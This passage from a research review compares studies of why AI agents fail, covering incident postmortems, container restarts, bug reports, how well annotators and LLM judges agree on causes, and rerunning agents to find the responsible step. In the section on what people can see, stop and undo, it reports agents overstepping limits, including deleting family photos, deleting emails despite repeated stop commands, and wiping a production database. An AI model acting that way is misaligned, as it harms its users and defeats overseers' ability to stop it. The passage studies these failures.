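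An annotator with only the trace of the last step would see error messages as input and an invented story as output, and would probably label the failure as invented information or misread tool output. That label would be reasonable, since a more careful model might have reported that its input contained only errors. But the annotator could not find the logging fault, which had taken effect before that step began.

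Wu therefore identifies three causes in each incident's postmortem: a trigger, a design flaw that spreads the problem, and whatever hides it from people. Wu argues that fixing only the trigger is superficial, because there will always be another malformed character.

Wu attributes all four fabrication incidents to bad input and says the model behaved as trained in each. But in one of them, the model call had failed and a simple text filter sent out leftover headings as a weekly review, so no model wrote the false text. A model therefore turned bad input into false claims in three of the 22 incidents.

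Agents triggered some of the other incidents themselves. One agent saved its "task complete" notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name the runtime reserved for a control file. The file's contents made the model answer every message with a fixed acknowledgement, which another component removed before delivery, so the user received no replies for 13 hours. The model would appear to be following its instructions in the trace of any one of those replies, because the mistake had occurred in an earlier run.

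The longest silent failure lasted 60 days. Backups to an external disk were failing because macOS denied scheduled programs access. It also denied the diagnostic tools access, so they returned nothing, and the diagnosis software recorded the empty output as normal. The agent in the git run made a similar mistake when it took a command's lack of output as a sign of success.

People found about 70% of the incidents by noticing something odd in the system's output, even though the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again.

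These figures describe one system on one computer. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without independent annotators, and Claude also helped build the system, co-wrote the postmortems and drafted the paper. Wu left out obvious failures, which partly explains the tests' poor record. Failures that nobody has noticed are missing too. Wu doesn't claim that the frequencies apply elsewhere, and the counts show how errors stayed hidden but don't measure how often each cause makes an agent fail.

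### Restarts, lost conversations and unfinished runs

Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, looked for one kind of hidden fault in 433 open-source agent systems. All of them use LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and run in containers, which package a program with the software it needs. Platforms such as Docker routinely stop, restart and replace containers, and replacing a container deletes any files the developer has not stored outside it. But agents may need to remember a conversation or wait indefinitely for a person's approval.

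From the documentation of LangGraph and the container platforms, the researchers derived 14 guarantees that a deployment must provide. They then checked each project's code and configuration:

- Of 265 systems that need to keep conversations, memories or paused runs, 99 (37.4%) lose them when the process restarts and 110 (41.5%) lose them when the platform replaces the container.
- Of 56 assessable systems that pause for human input, 23 lose the paused run in a restart.
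- Of 61 systems that run agents in the background, 54 have no mechanism for resuming an interrupted run. In 28 of those 54, the saved state survives a restart but nothing continues the work.

To test whether these faults cause real failures, the researchers ran 12 of the systems, all using the same model, and triggered seven kinds of platform event.

| Event | Test | Systems that failed |
|---|---|---|
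| Restart | The agent still has the earlier conversation | 1 of 3 |
| Restart during a pause for human input | The paused run can continue | 1 of 2 |
| Replacement of the container | The agent still has the earlier conversation | 3 of 4 |
| Stop during a run | The run finishes before shutdown | 2 of 2 |
| Stop while idle | The program receives the stop signal | 1 of 1 |
| Forced kill during a run | The run completes without a new request | 2 of 3 |
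| Forced kill after a completed step | The agent's saved state includes that step | 0 of 1 |
| Forced re-creation during a run | The run survives | 2 of 2 |
| Crash of the server process | The server restarts | 2 of 2 |
| First start | The system is ready within two minutes | 0 of 3 |

The researchers' predictions from reading the code were mostly right. Fourteen of the 16 predicted failures occurred, and so did all seven predicted successes that the researchers could score. These results don't estimate how often agents fail, because the researchers chose systems that they expected to pass or fail particular tests.

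Both wrong predictions were about the same system, whose downloaded software contained safeguards that were not in its repository. Mastouri and colleagues call their failure rates lower bounds because they counted a guarantee as broken only with positive evidence. But these two errors suggest that some of their verdicts could also be too harsh.

A person reading traces could easily misjudge such failures. If a container restarts overnight, the agent may answer the next morning without the earlier conversation. When the user complains of having to repeat an instruction, the problem looks like ordinary context loss by the model. Interruptions can also make an agent repeat work. After a forced kill, one research agent started over when it received the same request and repeated every model call. When LangGraph's server automatically resumed a run, it repeated the interrupted step, which could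 mean sending an email or taking a payment twice.

In several cases, the failure comes from conflicting settings in the framework and the platform, although neither malfunctions. LangGraph's production server allows running work up to 180 seconds to finish before a shutdown, but Docker by default kills the process after 10 seconds. All eight deployments that the researchers could assess had kept Docker's default. Of 13 repairs meant to let running work finish, 11 left the 10-second limit in place.

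The study shows how many systems would lose state in a restart, but it doesn't record how often restarts happen or how many users they affect. It also covers only public projects, and companies may deploy their own agents more carefully.

### Which bugs developers report

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes from 40 open-source agent projects. They sampled 385 faults and worked out the root cause of each from the reports, logs and fixes. The published counts add up to 361, and the percentages use that total.

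| Root cause | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data schema mismatch | One component produces data in a form that another can't use | 28.0% |
| Dependency drift | An external library or runtime no longer fits the agent software | 21.9% |
| State management | Components handle the agent's stored state inconsistently | 14.1% |
| Model interface instability | A model provider's interface differs from what the software expects | 11.6% |
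| Error propagation | The software loses or hides information about an earlier error | 8.0% |
| Ambiguous configuration | Components interpret the same setting differently | 4.2% |
| External API instability | Another outside service changes its interface | 3.3% |
| Five other causes | Including resource limits and wrong credentials | 8.9% |

Dependency drift, model interface instability and external API instability all concern software that someone else controls, and together they account for about 37% of the faults. In one case, an update to OpenAI's client library removed support for a timeout setting, and requests from AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent systems, began to fail. The share due to changes to that software is somewhat lower, because Shah and colleagues also count as dependency drift a library that did not support Windows.

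Many of these faults stop an agent before it begins a task. Failed builds and installations make up 17% of the recorded symptoms, and a study of traces would never include them because the agent never runs. Anomalies in the agent's behaviour, such as repeated steps, lost context or breakdowns between agents, make up only 6.8%, or 24 cases.

Shah and colleagues traced half of those 24 cases to the way the software managed its state. Some of the lost context and repeated steps in other studies may therefore have software causes that the annotators couldn't see. But half isn't a usable estimate of the share in those studies, because the sample consists of problems that developers recognised as bugs.

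The sample also comes mostly from frameworks, which account for 234 of the 385 faults, while finished applications account for only 37. A framework's maintainers can correct a parser or a version number, but they may never hear that an agent misunderstood someone's request.

### What people can see, stop and undo

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, to identify what went wrong between the agent and the people who used or encountered it.

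They rated autonomy as low when a person was involved each time the system contributed, and as high when the agent made and carried out decisions between points of human involvement. About 65% of the incidents had low autonomy, including many with ordinary chatbots. An incident can have several labels. The percentages below are the published counts divided by the number of incidents at each autonomy level.

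| Failure mode | All incidents | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *During the interaction* | | | |
| Unclear role: people don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Unclear provenance: they can't tell where information comes from | 224 | 40.6% | 16.5% |
| Limited visibility: they can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 4.2% | 7.9% |
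| Insufficient control: they can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 9.9% | 14.9% |
| Boundary violation: it does more than they delegated | 261 | 37.5% | 37.6% |
| *When something is wrong* | | | |
| Undetected failure: nobody notices before it has further effects | 152 | 25.2% | 15.7% |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but too late to stop | 60 | 1.3% | 22.3% |
| Failed intervention: an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't work | 42 | 5.5% | 7.0% |
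| No effective repair: people can't undo or remedy the harm | 42 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| *Over time* | | | |
| Behavioural drift: the agent departs from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| Overextended authority: old permissions carry over to new activities | 44 | 3.5% | 11.6% |
| Unhealthy dependency: people rely on it for support or judgement | 54 | 10.8% | 2.1% |

In one incident, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop but couldn't see which files it was removing, and found out only after a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. In another, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a Meta employee's emails and kept going despite repeated commands to stop. It deleted more than 200 messages before she got to her computer and ended the process. In a third, Google's Antigravity was clearing a project's cache when it deleted an entire drive partition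 with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

Wang and colleagues argue that people's ability to see, stop and undo an agent's actions depends on the deployment as well as the model. A coding agent in Cursor deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that the company had obtained for managing domains but that also allowed it to delete production data. A reader of the trace could fairly blame the agent, but a token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion.

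The argument is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by running one model on one task under different settings, an experiment they recommend. "No timely intervention" is also concentrated at high autonomy partly by definition, because they rated autonomy by how much an agent does between points of human involvement. The databases mostly contain incidents serious or strange enough for the press, and those involving highly autonomous agents are mainly recent, so Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in the counts.

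### Why software causes appear larger here

Part of the difference from annotated traces is real, because a benchmark usually runs an agent for a short time in a fresh environment, which leaves few chances for a restart or an incompatible update. Flash, which depends on live services, had a larger share of system failures (14%) than Barke and colleagues' other sources. Trace studies also miss some software faults. Zhao and colleagues excluded runs that infrastructure problems cut short, and a swallowed error leaves no explicit signal for Barke and colleagues' annotators to find.

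The rest of the difference comes from what people file as a bug. Shah and colleagues checked a sample of their candidate reports by hand and found that about a third were not bugs, including users' own mistakes, feature requests and problems that nobody could reproduce. They used GPT-4.1 to filter such reports out. An agent that misreads a request may read it correctly on the next try, so its mistakes are especially likely to look irreproducible. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) is even stricter and keeps only issues with a confirmed fix in the framework's core code, which excludes any failure that no change to that code would fix.

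*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examines 705 user-reported failures of open-source language models used outside agents, and attributes the main reliability problems to environments, configuration and deployment rather than to flaws in the models. A similar selection in what gets reported may explain this finding, since people who install a model themselves have more reason to report a crash than to report every poor answer.

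Some failures occur only when a model's mistake combines with a software fault. One of Wu's programs identified each part of a model's reply by its line number. When the model left out a line, every later part shifted, and users received messages with a separator in place of a title. An operator would report this as a bug in the program, though an annotator might blame the model for ignoring the format. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) treats bugs that appear only after a particular model response as a separate category, and looks for them in the issue trackers of Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI.

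A bug study also counts each reported defect once, however many runs fail because of it. A faulty update that breaks an agent for ten thousand users may appear as one bug, and an agent's failure to follow an instruction may not appear in the bug tracker at all, even if it happens in ten thousand sessions. The 28% for data schema mismatches therefore can't be compared with the 58% of failed runs that Zhao and colleagues attribute to epistemic errors.

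Practitioners' rankings of causes by frequency would help, but the available surveys don't include them. Shah and colleagues asked 145 practitioners to rate the relevance of each type of fault on a scale from 1 to 5. Faults in tools and integration had the highest average (4.04) and infrastructure faults had the lowest (3.93), although infrastructure faults were the largest group in the sample. The gap is tiny, but the ratings don't support the idea that infrastructure faults dominate in practice. One respondent wrote that many failures involve output that looks correct but is logically wrong, and another named coordination as the biggest problem in multi-agent systems.

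In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 38% of practitioners ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. This ranking doesn't identify why agents fail, since an unreliable agent may have a poor model or a poor connection to its database. In the study's interviews, some teams described limiting the damage agents can do by giving them read-only access or testing their changes in a sandbox. According to a summary of the 306-participant survey in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Such supervision probably keeps many agent errors out of incident records, because someone corrects them before they cause an incident.

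The container study is less exposed to these selection effects, since Mastouri and colleagues examined deployments whether or not anyone had reported a problem. More than a third of the systems that needed to keep their state would have lost it in a restart. This is good evidence that software faults are common in deployed agents, at least in open-source projects. But the researchers looked only for software faults, so we can't tell from their results whether these cause more failures than the agents' own mistakes.

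## How far can the cause labels be trusted?

Nearly all the shares of failures reported so far depend on a person or a language model reading a trace and choosing a label. The published figures for agreement between annotators look similar but measure different things.

### What the agreement figures measure

| Study | Agreement | What the annotators labelled | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | kappa 0.88 | Which of 14 failure modes appear in a trace | Rounds of five traces, with discussion after each |
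| Cemri and colleagues | kappa 0.79 | The same, with the final definitions | Traces from two systems new to the taxonomy |
| Barke and colleagues | mean kappa 0.89 | One cause per run | 30 runs |
| Zhao and colleagues | kappa 0.78–0.94, depending on the label | Causes, key steps and other features | 1,184 failed runs |
| Tang and colleagues | 79% exact match | All symptoms of an episode | 100 episodes |
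| Tang and colleagues | 65% exact match | All causes of an episode | The same 100 episodes |

The 0.88 for MAST measures agreement about which failure modes occurred in a trace. The annotators did not have to decide which one made the run fail. The figure also comes from the final rounds, after the experts had refined the definitions together, so the 0.79 is a better guide to how well the definitions work on unfamiliar traces.

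Barke and colleagues asked for one cause per run, and their three pairs of annotators reached kappas of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90. However, all 30 runs behind these scores came from the three settings in which the team had developed its categories, rather than from the 45 runs it had set aside to test whether the categories transferred.

Zhao and colleagues have by far the largest sample, but if both annotators started from the same Claude Opus 4.6 draft, some of their agreement may come from the draft. The main result, that epistemic errors outnumber competence errors, would still hold despite considerable disagreement. Assuming that the reported kappa of 0.83 for root causes refers to the nine error types, the annotators chose the same type in about 86% of runs. Competence errors would outnumber epistemic ones only if the annotators had wrongly resolved about nine-tenths of their disagreements,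 all in favor of epistemic errors.

The 65% agreement on causes in coding sessions is the lowest figure, partly because annotators had to choose exactly the same set of labels to count as agreeing. A rough calculation from the published shares gives a kappa of about 0.55. The 65% is also probably the most realistic estimate of how often two people agree on a cause, because the researchers drew the episodes at random and labelled them separately before discussing them.

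Causes are harder to label than symptoms because a symptom is something the agent visibly did. If a developer said to leave a file alone and the agent edited it, both facts are in the log. But an annotator has to infer whether the agent had lost the instruction, ignored it or thought it didn't apply. Tang and colleagues found that language models also agreed with one another less on causes (60%) than on most other labels. They suggest the difficulty is intrinsic, but their annotators worked from short episode records, so fuller logs might have settled some of the disputes.

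High agreement doesn't show that a cause is correct either. Annotators use the same trace and the same definitions, so they can all miss something that the trace doesn't contain, such as the logging fault behind Wu's invented "platform crisis".

### How accurate LLM judges are

Cemri and colleagues' judge matched the experts in 94% of its decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. When the judge's instructions contained no labelled examples, the kappa was only 0.58. High percentage agreement is easy to reach here because most failure modes are absent from most traces. The published figures imply that about 16% of the possible labels applied, so a judge that never marked a failure would have matched the experts about 84% of the time. Cemri and colleagues' judge missed 23% of the failure modes that the experts had marked, and 17% of those it reported were wrong. The test was small, since only 21 traces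 have labels from three experts.

In the coding sessions, GPT-5.4 matched the final expert labels in 84% of episodes for symptoms and 72% for causes. With 100 test episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the 72% is 63–80%. The two researchers settled the final labels by discussing their differences. If they always chose one of their two original answers, their own cause labels would have matched the final ones about 82% of the time on average, roughly ten points more than GPT-5.4's.

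An error rate of 28% matters most for rare causes. Suppose 40 of 1,000 episodes (4%) really result from context loss, each episode has one cause, and the judge is right 72% of the time in every category. The judge will correctly label about 29 of the 40 and mislabel about 269 of the other 960. The reported share of context loss depends on how many of those 269 it labels as context loss.

| Wrong labels that name context loss | Correct labels | False labels | Reported share |
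|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 0 | 2.9% |
| One in six | 29 | 45 | 7.4% |
| One in three | 29 | 90 | 11.9% |

If the errors were spread evenly over the six wrong categories, we would expect one in six errors on episodes with other causes to produce the label context loss. Most episodes with that label would then have another cause. Even if context loss never occurred, such errors would produce a reported share of 4.7%, slightly more than the 4.3% that Tang and colleagues published. Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but we can't tell from the published figure whether context loss is rare or moderately common.

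Barke and colleagues show that a judge's accuracy can vary widely from one cause to another. On τ-bench, a GPT-5 judge given their checklist and a list of rule violations identified every case of misinterpreted tool output. But in three attempts it identified none of the 13 runs with underspecified intent, the most common cause of failure there. A study that relied on this judge alone would have reported almost no underspecified intent among the τ-bench failures.

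Judges also mistake symptoms for causes. In the Magentic-One run with the missing PDF, the agents made a false assumption and were later stopped by a safety filter, but the judge identified the filter as the cause. In the Flash run with the faulty database endpoint, the violations shown to the judge pointed towards the agent's query.

### What small samples can show

Even if every label is correct, the shares are uncertain because they come from a sample. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard estimate of the range of true shares compatible with a sample.

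| Cause and source | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified intent, τ-bench | 13 of 39 | 33.3% | 21–49% |
| Misinterpreted tool output, τ-bench | 8 of 39 | 20.5% | 11–36% |
| Underspecified intent, Magentic-One | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8% |
| System failure, Flash | 6 of 42 | 14.3% | 7–28% |
| System failure, the other three sources | 2 of 128 | 1.6% | 0.4–5.5% |

These samples are large enough to show that underspecified intent was more common on τ-bench than on Magentic-One, and that system failures were more common on Flash than elsewhere. The τ-bench sample is too small to rank the causes within it, because the two most common causes differ by only five runs.

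Zhao and colleagues call 57.9% of command-line failures epistemic, with an interval of 55–61%. The real uncertainty is larger because the 1,184 failures come from only 89 tasks, and one misleading task can cause similar failures in many systems. The interval for context loss in the coding sessions is only 4.0–4.6% because there are more than 16,000 episodes. But a large sample doesn't correct the judge's errors, which could easily move that share outside the interval.

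### Finding the responsible step automatically

Some researchers ask a model to find the point where a run went wrong. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems, each labelled with the responsible agent and step. Of these, 126 come from algorithm-generated systems and 58 from hand-designed ones.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores. Step accuracy is how often a method identifies the exact step, and agent accuracy is how often it identifies the right agent. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve because an agent usually takes many steps, and picking any of them identifies the agent correctly.

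The original methods reached a step accuracy of at most 25.5% on the algorithm-generated systems and 8.8% on the hand-crafted ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared such scores with rules that ignore the content of a run. Always naming the last step is right for 12% of the hand-crafted systems, better than the original 8.8%. Always naming the first step is right for 16% of the algorithm-generated ones.

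Newer methods do much better on one part of the benchmark, the algorithm-generated systems. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, convert a trace into a graph of reasoning and actions and have a language model check it for specific kinds of violation. Their step accuracy ranges from 25% to 78% on the algorithm-generated systems and from 22% to 34% on the hand-crafted ones. The best result on the hand-crafted systems is 20 of 58 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 24–47%.

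Barke and colleagues also built a diagnostic tool, AGENTRX. It generates checks from the definitions of the agent's tools, any policy document and the trace so far. For example, one check compares the number of T-shirts an agent reported with the number in the tool's output. GPT-5 then uses the list of failed checks to name the critical step and its cause. The results below are the best of several configurations.

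| Source | Median length of a run | Correct step | Correct cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 36 steps | 42.7% | 47.0% |
| Flash | 3 steps | 82.5% | 65.9% |
| Magentic-One | 33 steps | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| Earlier datasets | 10 steps | 61.5% | 59.3% |

On τ-bench, the tool's step accuracy was more than double the 18.8% of an adapted Who&When method. Its high score on Flash is less impressive, because runs there have only about three steps and GPT-5 reached 80% without the checks. On long runs, the tool still disagreed with the annotators about the cause more than half the time.

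Some of a method's apparent errors on Who&When may only reflect how the dataset's creators chose which step to label. Barke and colleagues object that when the agents recovered from the labelled mistake, a method that names the later, unrecovered error is counted as wrong. Bi and colleagues add that Who&When usually labels the first possible mistake, and that more capable agents increasingly correct such mistakes themselves.

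Many runs also contain several errors that could be labelled the cause. In TRAIL, another collection of annotated traces, Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one marked error in 81% of 143 traces, with an average of four. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by inserting a known error into a run, but the insertion can leave clues to where the error is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one such dataset, ALFAgent, the inserted error was almost always the last step that contained any reasoning, so choosing that step gave the right answer 99.7% of the time.

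### Correcting the step and rerunning the agent

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that readers can't tell from a finished trace whether something caused a failure or just accompanied it. They recommend restoring the run to the moment before the suspected cause, changing only that cause, and letting the same agent continue. Zhao et al., Barke et al. and Tang et al. all assigned causes by reading traces.

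Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed τ-bench runs to look for decisive steps. After each step, they checked whether the correct actions could still bring the shop's or airline's database to the required final state. They called a step decisive if it was the agent's first database change that made this impossible. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, had such a step. In the others, the required state was still reachable when the agent gave up or handed the customer to a person.

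| Tasks | Agent's model | Failed runs | Runs with a verified decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Llama-3.1-8B | 154 | 36.4% |
| τ-bench, shop | Llama-3.1-8B | 442 | 2.3% |
| τ-bench, airline | Mistral-24B | 30 | 0% |
| τ²-bench, shop | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | CoderForge-32B | 198 | 7.6% |

This doesn't mean that 89% of cause labels on τ-bench are wrong, because the test detects only actions that make success impossible. An agent that fails to ask for a missing order number has made a mistake without doing anything irreversible. In such cases, convention decides which step gets the label. Naagarajan and Streif label the step where the agent gave up, which explains why always naming the last step was right in 67–96% of cases on the sets dominated by such failures. When they scored only failures with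 a verified step, the best rule of this kind did little better than guessing.

A failed run may succeed on a second try without any correction, so *MASIF* (2026) resumed failed multi-agent runs both with and without a correction to a suspected step. Corrections rescued substantially more runs than unchanged reruns in four of seven configurations. With MathChat on grade-school mathematics problems, however, unchanged reruns rescued 42.1% of the failures, and corrections brought no clear additional benefit. MathChat supplied more than a third of the MAST traces, so some of the flaws recorded there may come from runs that would have succeeded on another attempt. By contrast, *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of the failures in *Repair or Resample?* (2026).

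Canale and Soulis used the same kind of control to test how well models diagnose failures. Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer. The researchers kept 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat, and from which agents recovered at most 20% of the time when they resumed without a correction. A diagnosing model read each whole run and chose one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continued five times from the new action and five times from its own action.

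Replacement actions chosen by Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although the differences between models were not statistically reliable. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Still, in many of these runs, changing one action was enough to turn a repeated failure into a success. But the step where a correction repairs a run is not necessarily the step that caused the failure. In the git run, for example, moving the finished pages late in the run might have saved the task.

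Restoring a run exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and resumed each state with a fixed set of actions and no language model. Copies resumed from the same state always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls would fail, and saving that position removed the differences. The final result was the same in every case, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

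To test whether the environment caused a failure, researchers would have to change the environment and keep the agent the same, as Song and colleagues did when they improved the tools. *CARE* (2026), a method for improving customer-service agents in production, runs a similar test on individual failures. Where possible, it replays a failure while changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. If this doesn't isolate the cause, *CARE* labels the failure "unknown" or lists several causes, so that developers don't train a model to work around a broken tool.

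Sessions with real users are the hardest to test in this way. A researcher could restore the developer's files and add the missing detail to a vague request. But the developer's later messages were replies to what the agent did the first time, so someone would have to play the developer in the rerun, and a different reply could change the outcome as much as the clearer request.

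## How do the suspected causes compare across studies?

Researchers have rerun agents to test a suspected cause in only a few settings, so a broader comparison has to use labels that people and language models assigned by reading traces. Four studies define their labels precisely enough to compare: Zhao and colleagues on command-line tasks, Barke and colleagues on runs from four sources, Cemri and colleagues on multi-agent systems, and Tang and colleagues on developers' sessions.

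### Matching the labels to the causes

The table groups each study's labels under the five suspected causes and the sixth, misuse of available information. Labels in ordinary type have definitions that match the cause. Labels in italics are doubtful matches because they may also cover other causes.

| Cause | Zhao and colleagues | Barke and colleagues | Cemri and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
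|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment failure | Environment blocker | System failure; *guardrails triggered* | – | – |
| Underspecified instruction | – | Underspecified intent | *Failure to ask for clarification* | Underspecified instruction |
| Misread intent | – | Intent–plan misalignment | – | Misread intent, if the request was clear; *misread intent, if it was underspecified* |
| Context loss | *Specification neglect* | – | Loss of conversation history; *conversation reset* | Context loss; *instruction-following failure* |
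| Coordination breakdown | – | *Misinterpretation of tool output* | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, conversation reset; *task derailment, failure to ask for clarification, disobeying the role specification* | – |
| Misuse of available information | Specification neglect, output misreading, ignored signal; *false premise, premature action* | Misinterpretation of tool output, instruction or plan adherence; *invention of information* | Disobeying the task or role specification, ignoring another agent's input; *step repetition, unaware of termination conditions, reasoning–action mismatch, incorrect or incomplete verification* | Instruction-following failure, context loss, default-driven override; *premature action, scope overreach* |

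"Guardrails triggered" is hard to classify because it covers two kinds of obstacle. A paywall or CAPTCHA is part of the environment, but a refusal under a safety policy may come from the service that runs the model. "Specification neglect" may not be context loss, because the agent could have ignored the requirement rather than forgotten it. Either way, the agent had received the requirement, so the failure counts as misuse of available information.

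For misuse, a label is in ordinary type if it requires that the agent had already received the information. Barke and colleagues' adherence label meets this standard because annotators using their checklist must first confirm that all the required information was available at that step. Misinterpretation also meets it, since the agent must have received relevant output from a tool or another agent. Labels for false premises don't reliably meet it.

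*ACCORD* (2026) makes this distinction more clearly in its labels for AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. One label covers information the agent never fetched, another covers information it fetched but overlooked, and a third covers mistakes in logic or arithmetic made after the agent had seen everything it needed. With labels like these, Zhao and colleagues could have divided the false premises they found between the two meanings of "available".

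The failure modes that Cemri and colleagues list are the hardest to assign to a cause, because most describe behaviour. For example, an agent that repeats a finished step may have overlooked its record of that step or may no longer have the record. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between modes and warned that an automated judge might confuse the causes of modes with similar symptoms.

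In the next table, the lower figure in each range includes only the labels in ordinary type, and the upper figure also includes the doubtful ones. "Ruled out" means the cause could not occur because only one agent was at work. "No label" means the annotators had no category for the cause.

| Source and unit | Environment failure | Underspecified instruction | Misread intent | Context loss | Coordination breakdown | Misuse of available information |
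|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (failed runs) | 9% | no label | no label | 0–15% | ruled out | 23–58% |
| Barke and colleagues, τ-bench (failed runs) | 3% | 33% | 15% | no label | ruled out | 41–44% |
| The same, Flash | 14% | 19% | 0% | no label | 0–33% | 57–67% |
| The same, Magentic-One | 2–23% | 0% | 9% | no label | 0–34% | 52–61% |
| The same, earlier datasets | 0–2% | 0% | 7% | no label | 0–33% | 67–84% |
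| Cemri and colleagues (labels) | no label | 0–7% | no label | 3–5% | 5–21% | 15–74% |
| Tang and colleagues (episodes) | no label | 15% | 15–27% | 4–41% | no label | 43–64% |

Some labels count towards more than one cause, so the shares in a row can add up to more than 100%. Other labels, including gaps in knowledge, malformed tool calls and "cannot determine", fit none of the six causes. The sums for Tang and colleagues may be up to six percentage points too high, because 6% of their episodes have two cause labels.

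### Why a pooled average would mislead

A cause's average share across studies depends mostly on which studies one includes and whether one treats a missing label as zero. For example, underspecified instructions were decisive in 21 of Barke and colleagues' 170 runs, or 12%, although the share was 33% in one source and zero in two others. Zhao and colleagues had no such label, so adding their 1,184 failed runs as zeros would lower the average to 2%. Adding the 16,118 episodes of Tang and colleagues would then raise it to 14%, because that study would supply over 90% of the cases.

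The units differ as well, since the studies count failed runs, labels or episodes.

Each cause's share also depends on whether unexplained failures are counted. Tang and colleagues' judge could not determine the cause of 27% of episodes. Excluding these raises the share for underspecified instructions from 15% to 21%, and the lower figure for misuse from 43% to 59%. But the unexplained episodes are not a random sample. They include about half of the faulty implementations and half of the inaccurate self-reports, so excluding them gives less weight to coding errors.

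The rows also share some data. Barke and colleagues took their 44 Magentic-One runs from the Who&When dataset, and 35 of their 45 runs from earlier datasets came from Cemri and colleagues. Agreement between these rows is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies of separate runs.

### Low values fixed by design

Several of the lowest values reflect how the researchers set up the tasks:

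- **One agent cannot miscoordinate.** This applies to the command-line runs and to τ-bench.
- **A fully specified task cannot be vague.** The 0% for underspecified instructions on Magentic-One comes from questions designed to have one correct answer.
- **A fixed procedure leaves little intent to misread.** Flash's agents follow a troubleshooting guide for a known type of incident, which probably explains the 0% for misread intent.
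- **A frozen container cannot change between runs.** Terminal-Bench starts every run of a task in the same prepared environment. Unless the task downloads something, an interface can't change and a library update can't break the agent. The 9% for environment failure therefore covers mostly obstacles that were present from the start or arose during the run.

When a study has no label for a type of failure, annotators have to record it under another label. For example, if a Terminal-Bench instruction left out something that the tests checked, Zhao and colleagues' annotators would probably have recorded a false premise, which covers unverified assumptions about the task. Their 58% for epistemic errors may therefore include some failures caused by underspecified instructions.

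In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the main agent sometimes delegated work to subagents. The researchers merged the subagents' output into the main agent's turns before analysing them, so a misunderstanding between agents would look like one agent's mistake.

A low share is better evidence that a cause is rare if the cause could have occurred and the annotators had a label for it. For example, none of the 45 runs from earlier datasets failed because a tool or service was unreachable, but with so few runs, the true share could still be up to about 8%.

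### Environment failure

Under narrow definitions, environment failures make up between 0% and 14% of failed runs. The highest share is for Flash, which depends on live cloud services. For Magentic-One, the share rises from 2% to 23% if the definition also includes blocked pages and safety refusals.

It could rise further under a different rule. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports, from a text search of the Who&When logs, that the model provider's content filter stopped the run in 45% of the failures by hand-designed systems. The scaffold then gave a final answer that no agent had written.

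Who&When has 58 Magentic-One failures, so about 26 ended in a filter crash. If Barke and colleagues' 44 runs come from these 58, as they appear to, at least 12 of the 44 must have ended that way. Their annotators chose "guardrails triggered" for only nine, so they must have judged another error decisive in some of the crashed runs. The environment accounts for 2% of Magentic-One's failures if only unreachable services count, 23% if any decisive external obstacle counts, and perhaps 45% if every run that an external obstacle ended counts.

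MAST, the failure taxonomy from Cemri and colleagues, has no label for environment failures. Barke and colleagues ran their own diagnostic tool on 1,022 of the Cemri team's traces, and in 7.6% of them it assigned a label with no counterpart in MAST. These labels cover unreachable services and blocked access, but also missing tools and malformed calls, so environment failures should account for less than 7.6% of the traces if the tool was right. This estimate is rough because the tool often disagrees with human annotators about causes.

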